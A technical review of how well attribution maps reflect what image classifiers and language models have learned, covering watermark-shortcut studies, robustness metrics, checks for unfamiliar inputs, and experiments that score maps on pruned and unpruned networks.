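Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether popular attribution methods reveal what a network has learned. They trained small convolutional networks to tell 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs, with a translucent watermark in one of three roles:

- In the confounded setting, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it helped to predict the label.
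- In the balanced setting, half of each class had it.
- In the no-watermark setting, it never appeared in training, which makes it unfamiliar at test time.

Each network then received every test image twice, once with the watermark and once without. Clark and colleagues computed maps with Deconvolution (a relative of Guided Backpropagation), Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of LRP. They took absolute values and divided the average attribution in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. A result of 2 means pixels in that area received, on average, twice the attribution of pixels across the whole image.

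The table shows this relative importance for Integrated Gradients, averaged over cats and dogs. It also shows AUROC, the probability that the network scores a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat.

| Training setting | AUROC, no watermarks in test | AUROC, half of each class watermarked | Importance without watermark | Importance with watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.11 | 1.85 |
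| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.04 | 1.68 |
| No watermark | 0.90 | 0.87 | 1.19 | 2.38 |

The confounded networks had clearly learned the shortcut, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 on test data with the same bias to 0.79 on balanced data. The attribution maps hardly reflected this. Across all three settings, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been confounded or balanced in training explained at most 3%.

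The Laplace filter, which uses only the image and no network, gave almost the same results as Integrated Gradients on the balanced networks. The filter subtracts four times each pixel's value from the sum of its four neighbours' values, so it responds to edges and ignores flat areas. Its relative importance was about 1.69 with the watermark and 1.06 without. Clark and colleagues conclude that attribution depends far more on the salience of structures in the test image than on anything the network learned.

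The 3% figure comes from pooling images with and without watermarks, and the watermark's large effect inflates the total variation. For watermarked images alone, a rough recalculation from the published means and standard errors shows that the difference between confounded and balanced training explains about 9% to 19% of the variation. That is still too little to diagnose a single network from its maps, especially since the analysis averaged each image's score over five networks.

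The figure also leaves out the no-watermark networks, which gave the watermark more importance than either of the other groups did under every method. This difference explained 3% to 33% of the variation in the pooled analysis. Among watermarked images alone, the difference between no-watermark and confounded training explains roughly a quarter to two thirds of the variation, by the same recalculation. The training setting therefore affected the watermark's importance, but in the opposite direction from what a user looking for shortcuts would expect.

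Part of that excess may be faithful. Adding watermarks lowered the AUROC of the no-watermark networks from 0.90 to 0.87 and barely affected the balanced ones, so the unfamiliar watermark did disturb their outputs. But the confounded networks' AUROC fell the most, and their maps didn't give the watermark the highest importance, so importance doesn't match the effect on the output well either. This comparison is indirect, because AUROC depends on how images rank against each other. A direct test would compare the watermark's importance in each image with the change in output when it is removed.

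The lightness study by Clark and colleagues changed whole images. It used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, with each pixel stored as hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded setting, half of the animal images were darkened and half of the vehicle images were brightened. The AUROC of networks trained in this setting fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data. But four of the five attribution methods gave lightness more importance in brightened images and less in darkened ones, regardless of what the network had learned. The exception, deconvolution, showed no such dependence in the balanced and unmanipulated settings, and in the confounded setting it gave lightness slightly more importance in both brightened and darkened images.

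### Why the maps highlighted the watermark

In several methods, salience directly affects the size of an attribution. Integrated Gradients multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so with a baseline of zero, a brighter pixel gets a larger attribution for the same gradient. Gradient SHAP and LRP's epsilon rule contain the same factor. The watermark alone raised the area's relative brightness from 0.98 to 1.40.

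Clark and colleagues tested this by reversing the encoding, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. The pictures and the networks' accuracy stayed practically the same, but the watermark now lowered the area's importance for Gradient SHAP and LRP's epsilon rule. For Integrated Gradients, it did the same in the confounded and balanced networks but had no visible effect in the no-watermark ones. Much of the result for these three methods therefore comes from treating zero as absence. Deconvolution doesn't treat zero this way, and it highlighted the watermark under both encodings, so brightness can't be the only cause.

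Taking absolute values may have hidden some of what the networks learned. Suppose a watermark covers four pixels. In one network, each pixel adds 2 to the dog score, and in another they contribute +2, −2, +2 and −2. The average absolute attribution is 2 in both, but the signed averages are 2 and 0. In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) compared Integrated Gradients maps from a trained digit classifier with maps from the same network after randomising its weights. The rank correlation was 0 with signs kept but nearly 1 with absolute values, largely because about 80% of the pixels were black and got zero in both maps.

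Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, averaged the signed saliency values over each named segment of an image, such as "eyes" or "watermark", and then took the absolute value. They trained networks on images of horses and zebras, with watermarks on a varying share of the zebra images. When 15% or more of the zebra images had watermarks, the watermark stood out clearly among the 12 segments. Its average rank improved from about 2.3 at 25% to 1.5 at the highest shares, while the gap in accuracy between clean and watermarked images grew from 3.6% to 50%.

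Attribution can respond to a learned shortcut. Hinns and Martens had no balanced setting, so a larger share of watermarks made them both more familiar and more informative. Familiarity alone probably doesn't explain the trend, since the unfamiliar watermark got the most importance in the cat and dog study. But the two studies differ in their data and in how they score maps, so the use of signs may not fully explain their different results. Recomputing the cat and dog scores with signs would help show how much of the difference it explains.

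Default settings explain less of the watermark study's results. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, showed that Deconvolution and LRP's alpha-beta rule largely ignore a deep network's later layers. For rules that pass back only positive values, they proved why: each layer multiplies the attributions by a matrix without negative entries, and a long product of such matrices pushes almost any starting vector towards the same direction, so the last layer can do little more than rescale the map. They found the same problem with alpha at 2 and beta at 1, the setting used in the watermark study. But the study's other three methods don't have this fault, its networks had only five layers with weights, and the alpha-beta rule separated confounded from balanced training better than the other methods did.

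Silent channels could explain why unfamiliar watermarks received extra importance. The closest measurement comes from *GAIA* (2023), which reports that on photographs of unfamiliar categories, far fewer positions in the feature maps had a gradient of exactly zero, and the channels' average gradients included more extreme values. A position has a nonzero gradient only if an active route leads from it to the class score, so unfamiliar images seem to activate additional routes. But those routes may run through ordinary channels that are off in most familiar images.

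Clark and colleagues did not measure channels, so their study can't show whether silent ones contributed. Silent channels can't account for the confounded and balanced results, because those networks saw the watermark in training. Most likely, brightness and edges raise the importance everywhere, and the no-watermark networks respond more strongly because they were never trained to discount the watermark. Ordinary edge-detecting channels could produce that stronger response. Capping each channel at its training maximum and recomputing the maps would test this.

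### Separating an unstable map from an unstable network

Researchers often call an attribution method unreliable if a slight change to the input changes the attribution map a lot. This can be unfair on unfamiliar inputs, because the network's output may have changed too, and a faithful map should then change with it. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) shows how common this problem is. In one example, random noise of at most 0.05 per pixel made a network misclassify about half of the noisy copies, and noise of 0.06 raised that to 85%.

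They therefore compare maps only between inputs that the network treats alike. An input $\tilde{x}$ counts as similar to $x$ if

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \|x - \tilde{x}\|_2 \le \rho$$

where $F_y$ is the score of the predicted class. Their metric, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the map of $x$ and the maps of such neighbours, so lower is better. To find neighbours, they train a small image generator on about 1,500 copies of $x$ and penalise it for straying from the original score. This takes about three minutes for a chest X-ray.

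Kiourti and colleagues then compared well-trained networks with badly trained ones. OSR ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both, but older metrics did not. On CIFAR-10, for example, where the two networks had accuracies of 84% and 57%, an older sensitivity metric ranked Integrated Gradients last for the well-trained network and fourth for the badly trained one.

They wanted a stable ranking, but stability is weak evidence that OSR measures the right thing. An edge filter would also do well on OSR, since similar images have similar edges, and its score would not depend on the network. Their results point to this risk: SmoothGrad was the second most robust method and had the lowest score on a faithfulness metric similar to Sensitivity-N. Their limit of 5 for $\delta$ is also loose. If a class has one rival with a score of 0, a fall in its own score from 5 to 0 lowers its probability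 from 99% to 50%.

A network can produce the same output for different reasons. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ at the inputs (1.00, 1.01) and (1.01, 1.00). The output is 1.01 both times, but the gradient flips from (0, 1) to (1, 0). OSR would penalise the gradient for this, although the change correctly shows that the network switched from one input to the other. On an OOD input, a small change can switch the network between channels in the same way. If the attribution map changes while the output stays steady, an evaluator should compare the channels' activations before concluding that the method is at fault.

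### Plausible maps on unfamiliar data

A sensible-looking attribution map doesn't show that an input resembles the training data. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) compared gradient maps for pictures of clothing from two networks, one trained on clothing and the other only on handwritten digits. The maps looked much alike, with a structural similarity of 0.70 out of 1, but the rank correlation between their pixels was 0.001. The outline of a shirt appears in both maps because it is in the picture. In the paper's user study, people who saw maps for dog breeds that were not in the network's training data rejected the network because its labels were wrong, and made little use of the maps.

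Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether sensible-looking maps accompany correct outputs. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and applied them to X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi. For each finding that a network reported, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest, and they scored how well this concentration separated correct reports from false alarms. A score of 0.5 means that it gives no information about which reports are correct.

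For the convolutional network, the Grad-CAM maps scored 0.48 at detecting errors at the original hospital, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The network's own confidence scored higher, at 0.65 at the original hospital and 0.69 in Hanoi. After accounting for confidence, predictions with concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at the original hospital but more often right in Hanoi. Adding the maps to an error detector calibrated at the original hospital therefore made it perform worse in Hanoi. Much of this reversal probably reflects a different mix of diseases, since the maps carried almost no information about errors when only cases of a single finding were compared.

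Chapagai and colleagues also point out why a faithful map may not expose an error. In a network that averages its last feature maps and applies a linear layer, Grad-CAM without its final ReLU is proportional to the class activation map $M$, which satisfies

$$\sum_{u,v} M(u,v) = HW\,(z - b)$$

where $z$ is the class score, $b$ its bias and $H \times W$ the size of the map. With a score of 6, a bias of 1 and a 10×10 map, the values always add up to 500, whether or not the patient has the disease. The map rearranges the score over the image and adds no independent evidence. If a silent channel supplies part of the score, that part appears in the map as well.

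Other kinds of explanation also degrade on shifted data. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that this happens to methods that explain an output by selecting a small set of image regions, and proposed favouring regions whose effect persists under small changes to the weights. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied explainers that describe a network's activations as combinations of learned directions. These directions align with those active on familiar data, and the explanations became less faithful as the activations shifted away from them.

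### Checks for a single unfamiliar image

Three checks help establish whether the attribution map for a single OOD image is faithful and whether suspect channels are involved. The network $x_1 + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$ illustrates what each check can and can't detect.

A reader can compare the map with an edge filter by applying the Laplace filter to the image, taking absolute values and computing their rank correlation with the map. The reader can then compute the map's rank correlation with the image's brightness, and repeat both measurements on ordinary images to find the usual level. A high correlation means that the map's appearance is no evidence about the network, but it doesn't prove that the map is wrong. In the example, an edge filter would also highlight the bright label, which really does drive the output. Randomising the last layer is a useful additional test, because a map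 that barely changes can't depend much on the layer that computes the class scores.

Replacing the unfamiliar region with familiar content tests whether the attribution map is right. For a watermark, the best replacement is the same part of the photograph without the watermark. If that isn't available, the corresponding region from several ordinary images can be used instead. Replacing a region of equal size that the map ranks low serves as a control. In the example, substituting an ordinary corner lowers the output from 4 to 1, which confirms the map. If the output had stayed at 4, the map would have been highlighting a region that didn't matter.

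The replacement should be complete. *DECAF* (You, 2026) compared photographs of the same object against different backgrounds, revealing each pair gradually from a blurred image. Revealing them patch by patch instead of all at once raised the total difference in output along the way by nearly 80%. The part that agreed with the final difference barely changed, while responses in pairs with almost no final difference grew more than fourfold. A strong response to a half-covered region may therefore be poor evidence about the whole image.

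An analyst can disable the suspect channels by capping each one at its training maximum, as in the search for silent channels, and then recompute the output and the attribution map. In the example, the cap holds the ReLU at zero, the output falls to 1 and the corner's attribution falls from 3 to 0. A cap also blocks the gradient through any channel that exceeds it, so a gradient map can change even if the output hardly does. The size of each change matters, as well as whether it occurs.

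| Output after capping | Map after capping | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The capped channels drove the output, and the map captured this |
| Changes | Hardly changes | The map missed the capped channels' effect |
| Hardly changes | Changes | The map exaggerated channels whose effects were small or cancelled out |
| Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Other channels produced the output, possibly including duplicated ones that separated within their usual ranges |

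None of these checks shows what the network learned. To find that out, the evaluator has to count how often the feature occurs in each class of the training images and measure how accuracy changes when that association disappears, as it did for the watermarks. Pasting the feature onto ordinary images and finding that it always favours the same class is not enough, because a silent channel's weight has a fixed sign and can push every image towards one class even if the network didn't learn to do this from any training image.

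## How to prune the network and repeat the evaluation

Capping a suspect channel shows whether it affected the output for one unfamiliar image. To learn whether suspect channels affect a whole evaluation, an evaluator can remove them from a copy of the network and run the evaluation on both versions. If the copy gives the same outputs on ordinary images, any change in the maps or scores must come from how the removed channels respond to other inputs. These include ordinary images with tiny changes, since a gradient measures how the output responds to such changes.

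Engineers usually prune networks to save memory and computing time. Structured pruning removes whole channels, attention heads or layers, and unstructured pruning removes single weights. Fine-tuning then recovers the lost accuracy. Most of the evidence on pruning and attribution comes from networks compressed this way, which differ from the originals in more than their redundant channels.

### Scoring both sets of maps on both networks

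The experiment has five steps:

1. List the suspect channels from the recordings on ordinary and masked images. Fix the test images, the classes to explain, the baselines, the fill, the step size and the random seeds.
2. Remove the suspects from a copy of the network. Set silent channels to zero, and transfer the outgoing weights of duplicated channels to the channels that reproduce them. Do not fine-tune the copy.
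3. Run both networks on ordinary images that played no part in choosing the channels, and compare the probabilities of the classes to explain.
4. Compute attribution maps for the test images on both networks.
5. Score both sets of maps on both networks, which gives four results.

Step 2 can go wrong in networks with BatchNorm, because pruning tools often zero a channel's filter, which comes before BatchNorm. The silent channel in the earlier example has a BatchNorm scale of 1 and an offset of −6. If its raw values average −8 with a standard deviation of 1, zeroing the filter sets the raw value to 0, which is eight standard deviations above average, so the channel outputs 2 on every image. The evaluator should zero the channel after the ReLU instead.

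The smaller the differences the evaluator wants to measure, the more closely the probabilities must match in step 3. RISE and Grad-CAM differed by only 0.015 in Deletion area on ResNet50. If pruning shifts the ordinary probabilities by 0.05, the evaluator can't conclude anything from a difference that small.

In the four-pixel network from the worked examples, two target pixels each add 1 to the class score, and a silent channel adds 2 for each target pixel that an evaluator blacks out. Removing the channel doesn't change the unedited image's score of 2. With a black baseline, the original network's occlusion map ranks the background first, while the pruned network's map ranks the target first. The table gives the Deletion areas, where lower is better.

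| | Scored on the original network | Scored on the pruned network |
|---|---|---|
| Map from the original network | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Map from the pruned network | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The top left cell is the usual evaluation. The bottom left cell applies the same test to the pruned network's map, so the left column compares two maps on one network. The top right cell tests the original map on the pruned network, which lacks the suspect channels, and the bottom right cell uses the pruned network for both the map and the test.

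Here, each map scores better on the network that produced it. The original map scored well in the usual test because both the map and the test depended on the silent channel. If the pruned network's map had scored better in both columns, the suspect channels would have been making the original map worse, but the usual test would still have shown the damage. If the original map had scored better in both, the removed channels would probably have mattered on ordinary images, and the evaluator should recheck step 3.

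The area falls from 2.5 in the top left cell to 0.5 in the bottom right, but part of that drop comes from changing the tested network rather than the map. With the original map, changing only the tested network lowers the area from 2.5 to 1.5. Comparing only the top left and bottom right cells would therefore overstate how much pruning improved the explanation.

An evaluator comparing several attribution methods ranks them separately in each cell. If Grad-CAM beats Integrated Gradients on the original network but loses to it on the pruned one, and both tests use the same maps, the ranking depends on the removed channels.

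The plain gradient and Grad-CAM can also help check the pruning. A silent channel contributes nothing to either map on an ordinary image, so removing it should leave both maps unchanged. If either map changes, one of the removed channels was active on that image or duplicated another.

When two channels are duplicates, the evaluation needs one more run so that each is removed once. Suppose the output is $5A - 4B$ and the two channels are equal on the training data. Removing B and transferring its weight to A leaves an output of A, while removing A and transferring its weight to B leaves B. Both pruned networks match the original on ordinary images, but their attribution maps can highlight different pixels. If the best attribution method depends on which channel remains, the data do not determine which method is best.

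### Controls with randomly chosen channels

Removing any channels might disturb a network's response to masked images, so the evaluator needs to check whether removing the suspect channels has a different effect from removing others. The simplest control is to remove the same number of other channels from each layer at random, and to repeat this several times. However, removing random channels usually changes the outputs on ordinary images too. A better control uses other channels whose removal changes those outputs about as little as removing the suspect channels does.

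There may not be enough matching channels for the control. Zhang (2026; not the lead author of AttributionLab) had this problem with single weights in *Sparse but Not Simpler*. Zhang pruned a vision transformer, then restored the removed weights inside the small set of internal units that supports decisions about one class. The control restored weights from outside that set, matched by layer and pruning score. For some classes the control had up to 9% too few weights, so Zhang added a run in which both conditions restored the same number. Restoring the weights inside the set undid 94% of the pruning damage, compared with 8% for the control. An evaluator who runs out of matching channels can likewise remove fewer channels in both conditions.

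If removing the suspected channels changes the ranking of attribution methods and removing matched channels does not, the suspected channels are responsible. If both removals change the ranking, it is unreliable because the network is sensitive to damage in general.

### Fine-tuning, confidence and accuracy

Fine-tuning changes the weights of every remaining channel, so a difference between the pruned and unpruned networks could come from the extra training rather than the removed channels. If only a fine-tuned pruned network is available, the comparison should include an unpruned copy with the same fine-tuning.

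A change in confidence distorts the scores even if the maps are equally good. Suppose deleting pixels in the order of a map leaves 50%, 20% and then 0% of the starting probability on both networks. If one network starts at 0.9 and the other at 0.6, the second has a Deletion area one third smaller. Its Insertion area would also be smaller, so it would look better on Deletion but worse on Insertion. Dividing each curve by the network's starting probability removes this effect.

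Researchers often score each network only on images it classifies correctly, so a change in accuracy can change which images enter the test. If pruning makes a network misclassify the hardest images, its average score comes from easier ones. The evaluator should use only images that both networks classify correctly and explain the same class for both networks.

### Normalised AOPC

Two networks can have equal confidence on an image and still differ in the best score that any map could reach. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, propose a correction for this. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average fall in the output as an evaluator removes $N$ features in the map's order:

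$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x) - f(x \text{ with the first } i \text{ features removed})\big]$$

When the highest-ranked features are removed first, a higher score is better. Edin and colleagues use two linear models to illustrate the problem. Each model takes four inputs, all equal to 1. The first has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both models output 1, and their weights are the correct attributions. Yet the correct attributions score 0.75 on the first model and 0.90 on the second, because the second relies mostly on one feature.

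If the second model's map swaps the two most important features, its score falls to 0.775, which is still higher than the score of the first model's perfect map.

The correction compares each score with the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of the features can produce on the same network and input:

$$\text{normalised AOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

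The possible scores run from 0.50 to 0.75 on the first model and from 0.35 to 0.90 on the second. Both correct maps now score 1, and the map with the swapped features scores 0.77.

Pruning can raise the highest possible faithfulness score by removing backup evidence. One of the models that Edin and colleagues built adds 0.7 to its output if at least one of two features is present, and 0.3 if at least one of two others is. No map can score above 0.6 for this model, because removing one feature of a pair doesn't change the output while the other remains. If pruning removed the network's use of one feature in each pair, the output on the complete input would still be 1, but the highest possible score would rise to 0.925. The pruned network's maps would then appear more faithful merely because the network had lost its backups.

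Trying every order is feasible only for short inputs. For longer inputs, Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial orders. In their experiments, which cover only text classifiers, keeping five orders was enough on most datasets, but one dataset needed 1,000. For an image split into 50 segments, keeping five orders would take about 12,500 runs of each network. Ranking all 50,176 pixels of a typical image would be infeasible. If all orders give nearly the same AOPC, dividing by the small gap between the highest and lowest values also magnifies noise.

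Normalisation does not remove errors that a silent channel causes, because the search for the highest score also uses that channel. The normalised scores for the four-pixel example are below, and a higher score is now better.

| | Scored on the original network | Scored on the pruned network |
|---|---|---|
| Map from the original network | 1 | 0 |
| Map from the pruned network | 0 | 1 |

An evaluator who scored each map only on its own network would conclude that both were perfect. Normalisation makes the two columns comparable, but the disagreement appears only when the evaluator also scores each map on the other network.

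### Early studies of pruned networks

None of the pruning studies discussed here scores one network's maps on the other. Hanxiao Tan's *Evaluating explanation robustness to model pruning* (2024) appears to use the pruning method closest to the one described here. According to *Smaller is Better* (Suwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025), Tan removed the neurons that seemed least important without fine-tuning, and the explanations could collapse even though the predictions stayed the same. The four-cell design could help to interpret such a collapse, since the collapsed map may be wrong about the pruned network or may show that the original map depended on unimportant neurons.

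In *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed that pruning can make Grad-CAM less accurate at locating objects. They trained VGG16 to recognise objects in the Pascal VOC photographs, removed 70% of its channels in one step, and fine-tuned it. They then used hand-drawn outlines to measure how well Grad-CAM separated each object's pixels from the rest of the picture, where a perfect separation scores 100 and a random one scores 50. On correctly classified images, the score fell from 88.79 to 79.98. Unstructured pruning removed 97% of the weights in 16 rounds but lowered the score less, to 84.13.

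These scores measure which parts of the image the maps highlight, not whether the maps are faithful. Park and colleagues suggest that a compressed network has less capacity for its usual procedures and uses shortcuts instead. If so, a map that highlights a boat before pruning and the surrounding water afterward may correctly show what the pruned network now uses.

The comparison also has the problems described above. The network's mean average precision, a measure of how well it recognises objects, fell from 91.83 to 83.76, and each network was scored on the images it classified correctly. Park and colleagues then added a penalty during fine-tuning that kept the maps close to the original ones. The overlap recovered to 88.34 and the precision to 89.07. Overlap and recognition improved together, so it is hard to attribute the original fall in overlap to the maps alone.

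In *Less Is More* (2023), Weber and colleagues later asked people to judge Grad-CAM maps from pruned networks. *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations*, by Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues, reports that people preferred the maps from moderately pruned networks to those from the originals. This preference is not evidence that the maps are faithful.

### Three studies from 2025

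The traffic-sign study by Suwal and colleagues includes networks pruned without fine-tuning, which makes it more relevant to the proposed experiment. They trained VGG-16 on American and German signs, then removed about 20% of the individual weights or 10% of the filters. They tested three gradient-based methods with ROAD, which fills in removed pixels from their neighbours, and rated a method higher when accuracy fell faster.

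On the American signs, almost all the pruned networks lost accuracy faster than the original. Suwal and colleagues conclude that pruning makes explanations more faithful. On the German signs, the curves of the pruned and unpruned networks overlapped. The researchers show these results as curves without summary scores, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

A faster fall in accuracy could also mean that the pruned networks are less tolerant of missing pixels. Their accuracy on intact American signs was lower, at about 94% to 95% without fine-tuning, compared with 97.6% for the original. An unpruned ResNet-18 kept nearly all its accuracy as pixels were removed, which Suwal and colleagues take as a sign of unfaithful maps. But a network that can recognise a sign from whatever remains would produce the same flat curve even with a perfect map. Testing each network on images with pixels removed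 in random order would help separate the two explanations.

Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, found that the effect of pruning depends on the attribution method and the amount removed. They pruned up to 70% of the weights in a ResNet-18 on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The plain gradient's ROAD score was best at about 20% pruning. Integrated Gradients hardly changed up to 20%, improved beyond 30%, and did best at 50% to 70%.

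Accuracy can't explain this pattern, because it stayed between 83% and 86% throughout. However, after each round of pruning, Suwal and colleagues reset the remaining weights to their initial values and trained the network again, so the pruned networks could have learned different features from the original. They call the pruning structured in their conclusion, but they removed single weights and left the channels in place.

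Demetriou and colleagues studied networks that perform several tasks at once, such as labelling every pixel of a street scene and estimating its distance from the camera. They scored Grad-CAM with IROF, a metric that removes image segments in order of importance and divides the output by its starting value. With unstructured pruning, the scores stayed roughly stable up to 90% sparsity (the share of weights removed). With structured pruning, they could fall faster at high sparsity; on depth estimation, for example, they stayed stable only up to about 75%.

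Demetriou and colleagues' results seem to favour unstructured pruning, but they can't show how much of the difference comes from the pruning method, because each method was applied to a different combination of network, tasks and data. The unstructured method ran on the DeepLab network with indoor scenes, while one of the structured methods ran on a different network with street scenes.

### A vision transformer with a fine-tuned control

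Zhang's experiments on the DeiT-III vision transformer include two controls that the earlier studies lack: an unpruned network with the same fine-tuning and a random pixel order for every network. The pruning method, Wanda, multiplies each weight's size by the activation it receives and removes the weights with the smallest products. The table gives results for 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The last column is the Deletion area for a random order minus the area for the map, so higher is better.

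| Network | Confidence | Insertion | Insertion divided by confidence | Deletion | Deletion, random order | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.775 | 0.599 | 0.770 | 0.216 | 0.394 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned, not pruned | 0.889 | 0.708 | 0.790 | 0.210 | 0.385 | 0.18 |
| 70% pruned, fine-tuned | 0.857 | 0.662 | 0.766 | 0.180 | 0.317 | 0.14 |
| 90% pruned, fine-tuned | 0.591 | 0.354 | 0.577 | 0.084 | 0.093 | 0.01 |

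Pruning the network by 70% raises the Insertion area from 0.599 to 0.662, but the difference almost disappears after dividing by confidence (0.770 against 0.766). Fine-tuning made the network more confident, which raised the raw score. The pruned network does worse than the fine-tuned control on both measures.

Deletion gives an even more misleading result. The 90% pruned network has by far the best area, 0.084, but deleting pixels at random gives 0.093, so its maps are barely better than a random order. The network loses confidence whichever pixels are deleted. It is similarly sensitive to changes to its internal units. When Zhang replaced a random 10% of them with their average values, the original network kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70% pruned one kept 50%, and the 90% pruned one kept 2%.

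The two corrections can also disagree. Zhang made another version with 70% pruning and retrained it to match the original's outputs instead of the labels. The pruned version's Insertion area divided by confidence was 0.738, lower than the original's 0.770. But its advantage over a random order was higher, 0.26 versus 0.20, because random insertion scored so poorly on it. Neither correction is clearly right, so a study should report both along with the raw scores.

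The lightly pruned networks offer indirect evidence about whether silent channels distort the scores. Wanda removes a nearly inactive channel's outgoing weights early, because the product of weight magnitude and input activation is close to zero. After 10% pruning and fine-tuning, the Insertion area was 0.702, compared with 0.708 for the fine-tuned control, and the Deletion area was 0.206, compared with 0.210. The changes might have been larger if unused channels strongly distorted this network's scores. But fine-tuning could have masked the effect, and Zhang scored each network only on its own maps.

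### Medical images

Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, tested four ways of choosing which weights to remove, using chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. Two of the methods, SNIP and GraSP, use gradients. Of the other two, one removes the smallest weights and one removes weights at random. They removed up to 95% of the weights and scored Grad-CAM with a version of AOPC that divides each fall in probability by the starting probability.

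Faithfulness stayed fairly stable with SNIP and GraSP. It collapsed at high sparsity when the smallest weights were removed first, and soon after pruning began when weights were removed at random. Khalid and colleagues conclude that gradient-based pruning preserves explanations better. But they fine-tuned only the networks pruned with SNIP and GraSP. They acknowledge that the difference reflects both the choice of weights and the training, so we can't tell from the experiment which one preserved the scores.

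They traced the collapse to the gradients that Grad-CAM uses. In ResNet-50 on chest X-rays, 29.2% of these gradients were close to zero in the original network. At 95% sparsity, the share was 30.0% after pruning with SNIP and 100.0% after removing the smallest weights. In the network without its smallest weights, only 3.4% of the activations were close to zero, so its channels were still responding to the images.

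This may be because pruning removed nearly all the connections between the channels and the class scores. The output of such a network hardly depends on the image, so every map gets an AOPC near zero, however good the explanation method is. If Khalid and colleagues used the last convolutional layer, as is usual, each gradient equals a final classifier weight divided by the 49 positions in the feature map. Gradients below their threshold of 0.0001 then correspond to classifier weights below 0.0049.

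The four-cell design would suit the GraSP results. Soon after pruning began, GraSP's maps overlapped much less with the original network's maps, but their faithfulness scores did not fall much. Testing each network's maps on the other network would show whether the networks rely on different regions or both sets of maps work equally well.

### Language models without some of their attention layers

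Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed up to 16 attention layers from each of five language models. An attention layer lets the model combine information from different words. They started with the layers that changed their input least and did not retrain the models. On eight datasets, they computed attributions with LIME and Kernel SHAP and measured comprehensiveness, where higher is better, and sufficiency, where lower is better.

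The results for Llama-3 8B with LIME on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, show how far faithfulness can move without accuracy.

| Layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.349 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.342 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.823 | 0.336 | 0.116 |
| 16 | 0.807 | 0.373 | 0.110 |

Removing one layer barely changed accuracy but cut comprehensiveness by more than three quarters. Removing three more layers restored most of the lost comprehensiveness. The first layer was still missing then, so its removal alone can't have made the model impossible to explain.

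Tropeano and colleagues suggest that a fall in confidence explains part of the general decline, because both metrics use probabilities. They did not normalise the scores by their possible range. They also measured accuracy on all 3,270 questions but faithfulness on a sample of 200.

This study has much of what the four-cell design needs, including maps from the original and pruned models for the same texts and no fine-tuning. Scoring the original maps on the model with one layer removed would show whether the maps got worse or the model reacted differently to missing words. However, whole attention layers are much larger than the suspect channels in the proposed experiment, and probabilities can change even when accuracy doesn't.

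### Why the results conflict

The most favourable results, from traffic signs and ImageNette, both rely on how quickly accuracy falls as the highest-ranked pixels are removed. This measure can mislead because a pruned network may be more fragile, losing accuracy faster whichever pixels are removed. In Zhang's study, heavy pruning also improved deletion scores, but it improved the scores for random deletion even more. The two favourable studies may therefore have measured fragility as well as better maps. Zhang's networks were much more fragile at 70% and 90% pruning than at 10%, so fragility may not explain gains from light pruning.

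Fine-tuning affects results in different ways. In Zhang's study, it raised Insertion scores without any pruning. In the medical study, it probably kept the SNIP and GraSP networks working at sparsity levels where the untrained ones failed. The ImageNette study retrained from the initial weights, so its results apply to newly trained networks.

The kind of pruning also matters, because single weights, channels and attention layers play different roles. Unstructured pruning removes single weights and can leave every channel in place, including silent ones. Structured pruning can remove silent channels, but the usual methods don't target them specifically, since they rank channels by measures such as filter size. Removing an attention layer removes a whole step of the computation, although the residual connection around the layer still carries its input forward.

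Architecture may explain some of what remains. On BoolQ, removing one attention layer by the same pruning rule lowered comprehensiveness from 0.384 to 0.088 in Llama-3 8B, but only from 0.603 to 0.596 in Qwen-3 8B. However, the rule removed a different layer from each model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

### Two risks of relying on the pruned network

A pruned network can match the original's outputs on ordinary images and still be an unreliable standard for masked ones. In *Lost in Pruning* (2021), Liebenwein and colleagues found that networks pruned to the same test accuracy can differ on OOD data. A pruned network may be as accurate as the original on clean photographs but less accurate on noisy or corrupted ones. Faithfulness tests use heavily altered images, so the pruned network may respond to them in ways the original does not.

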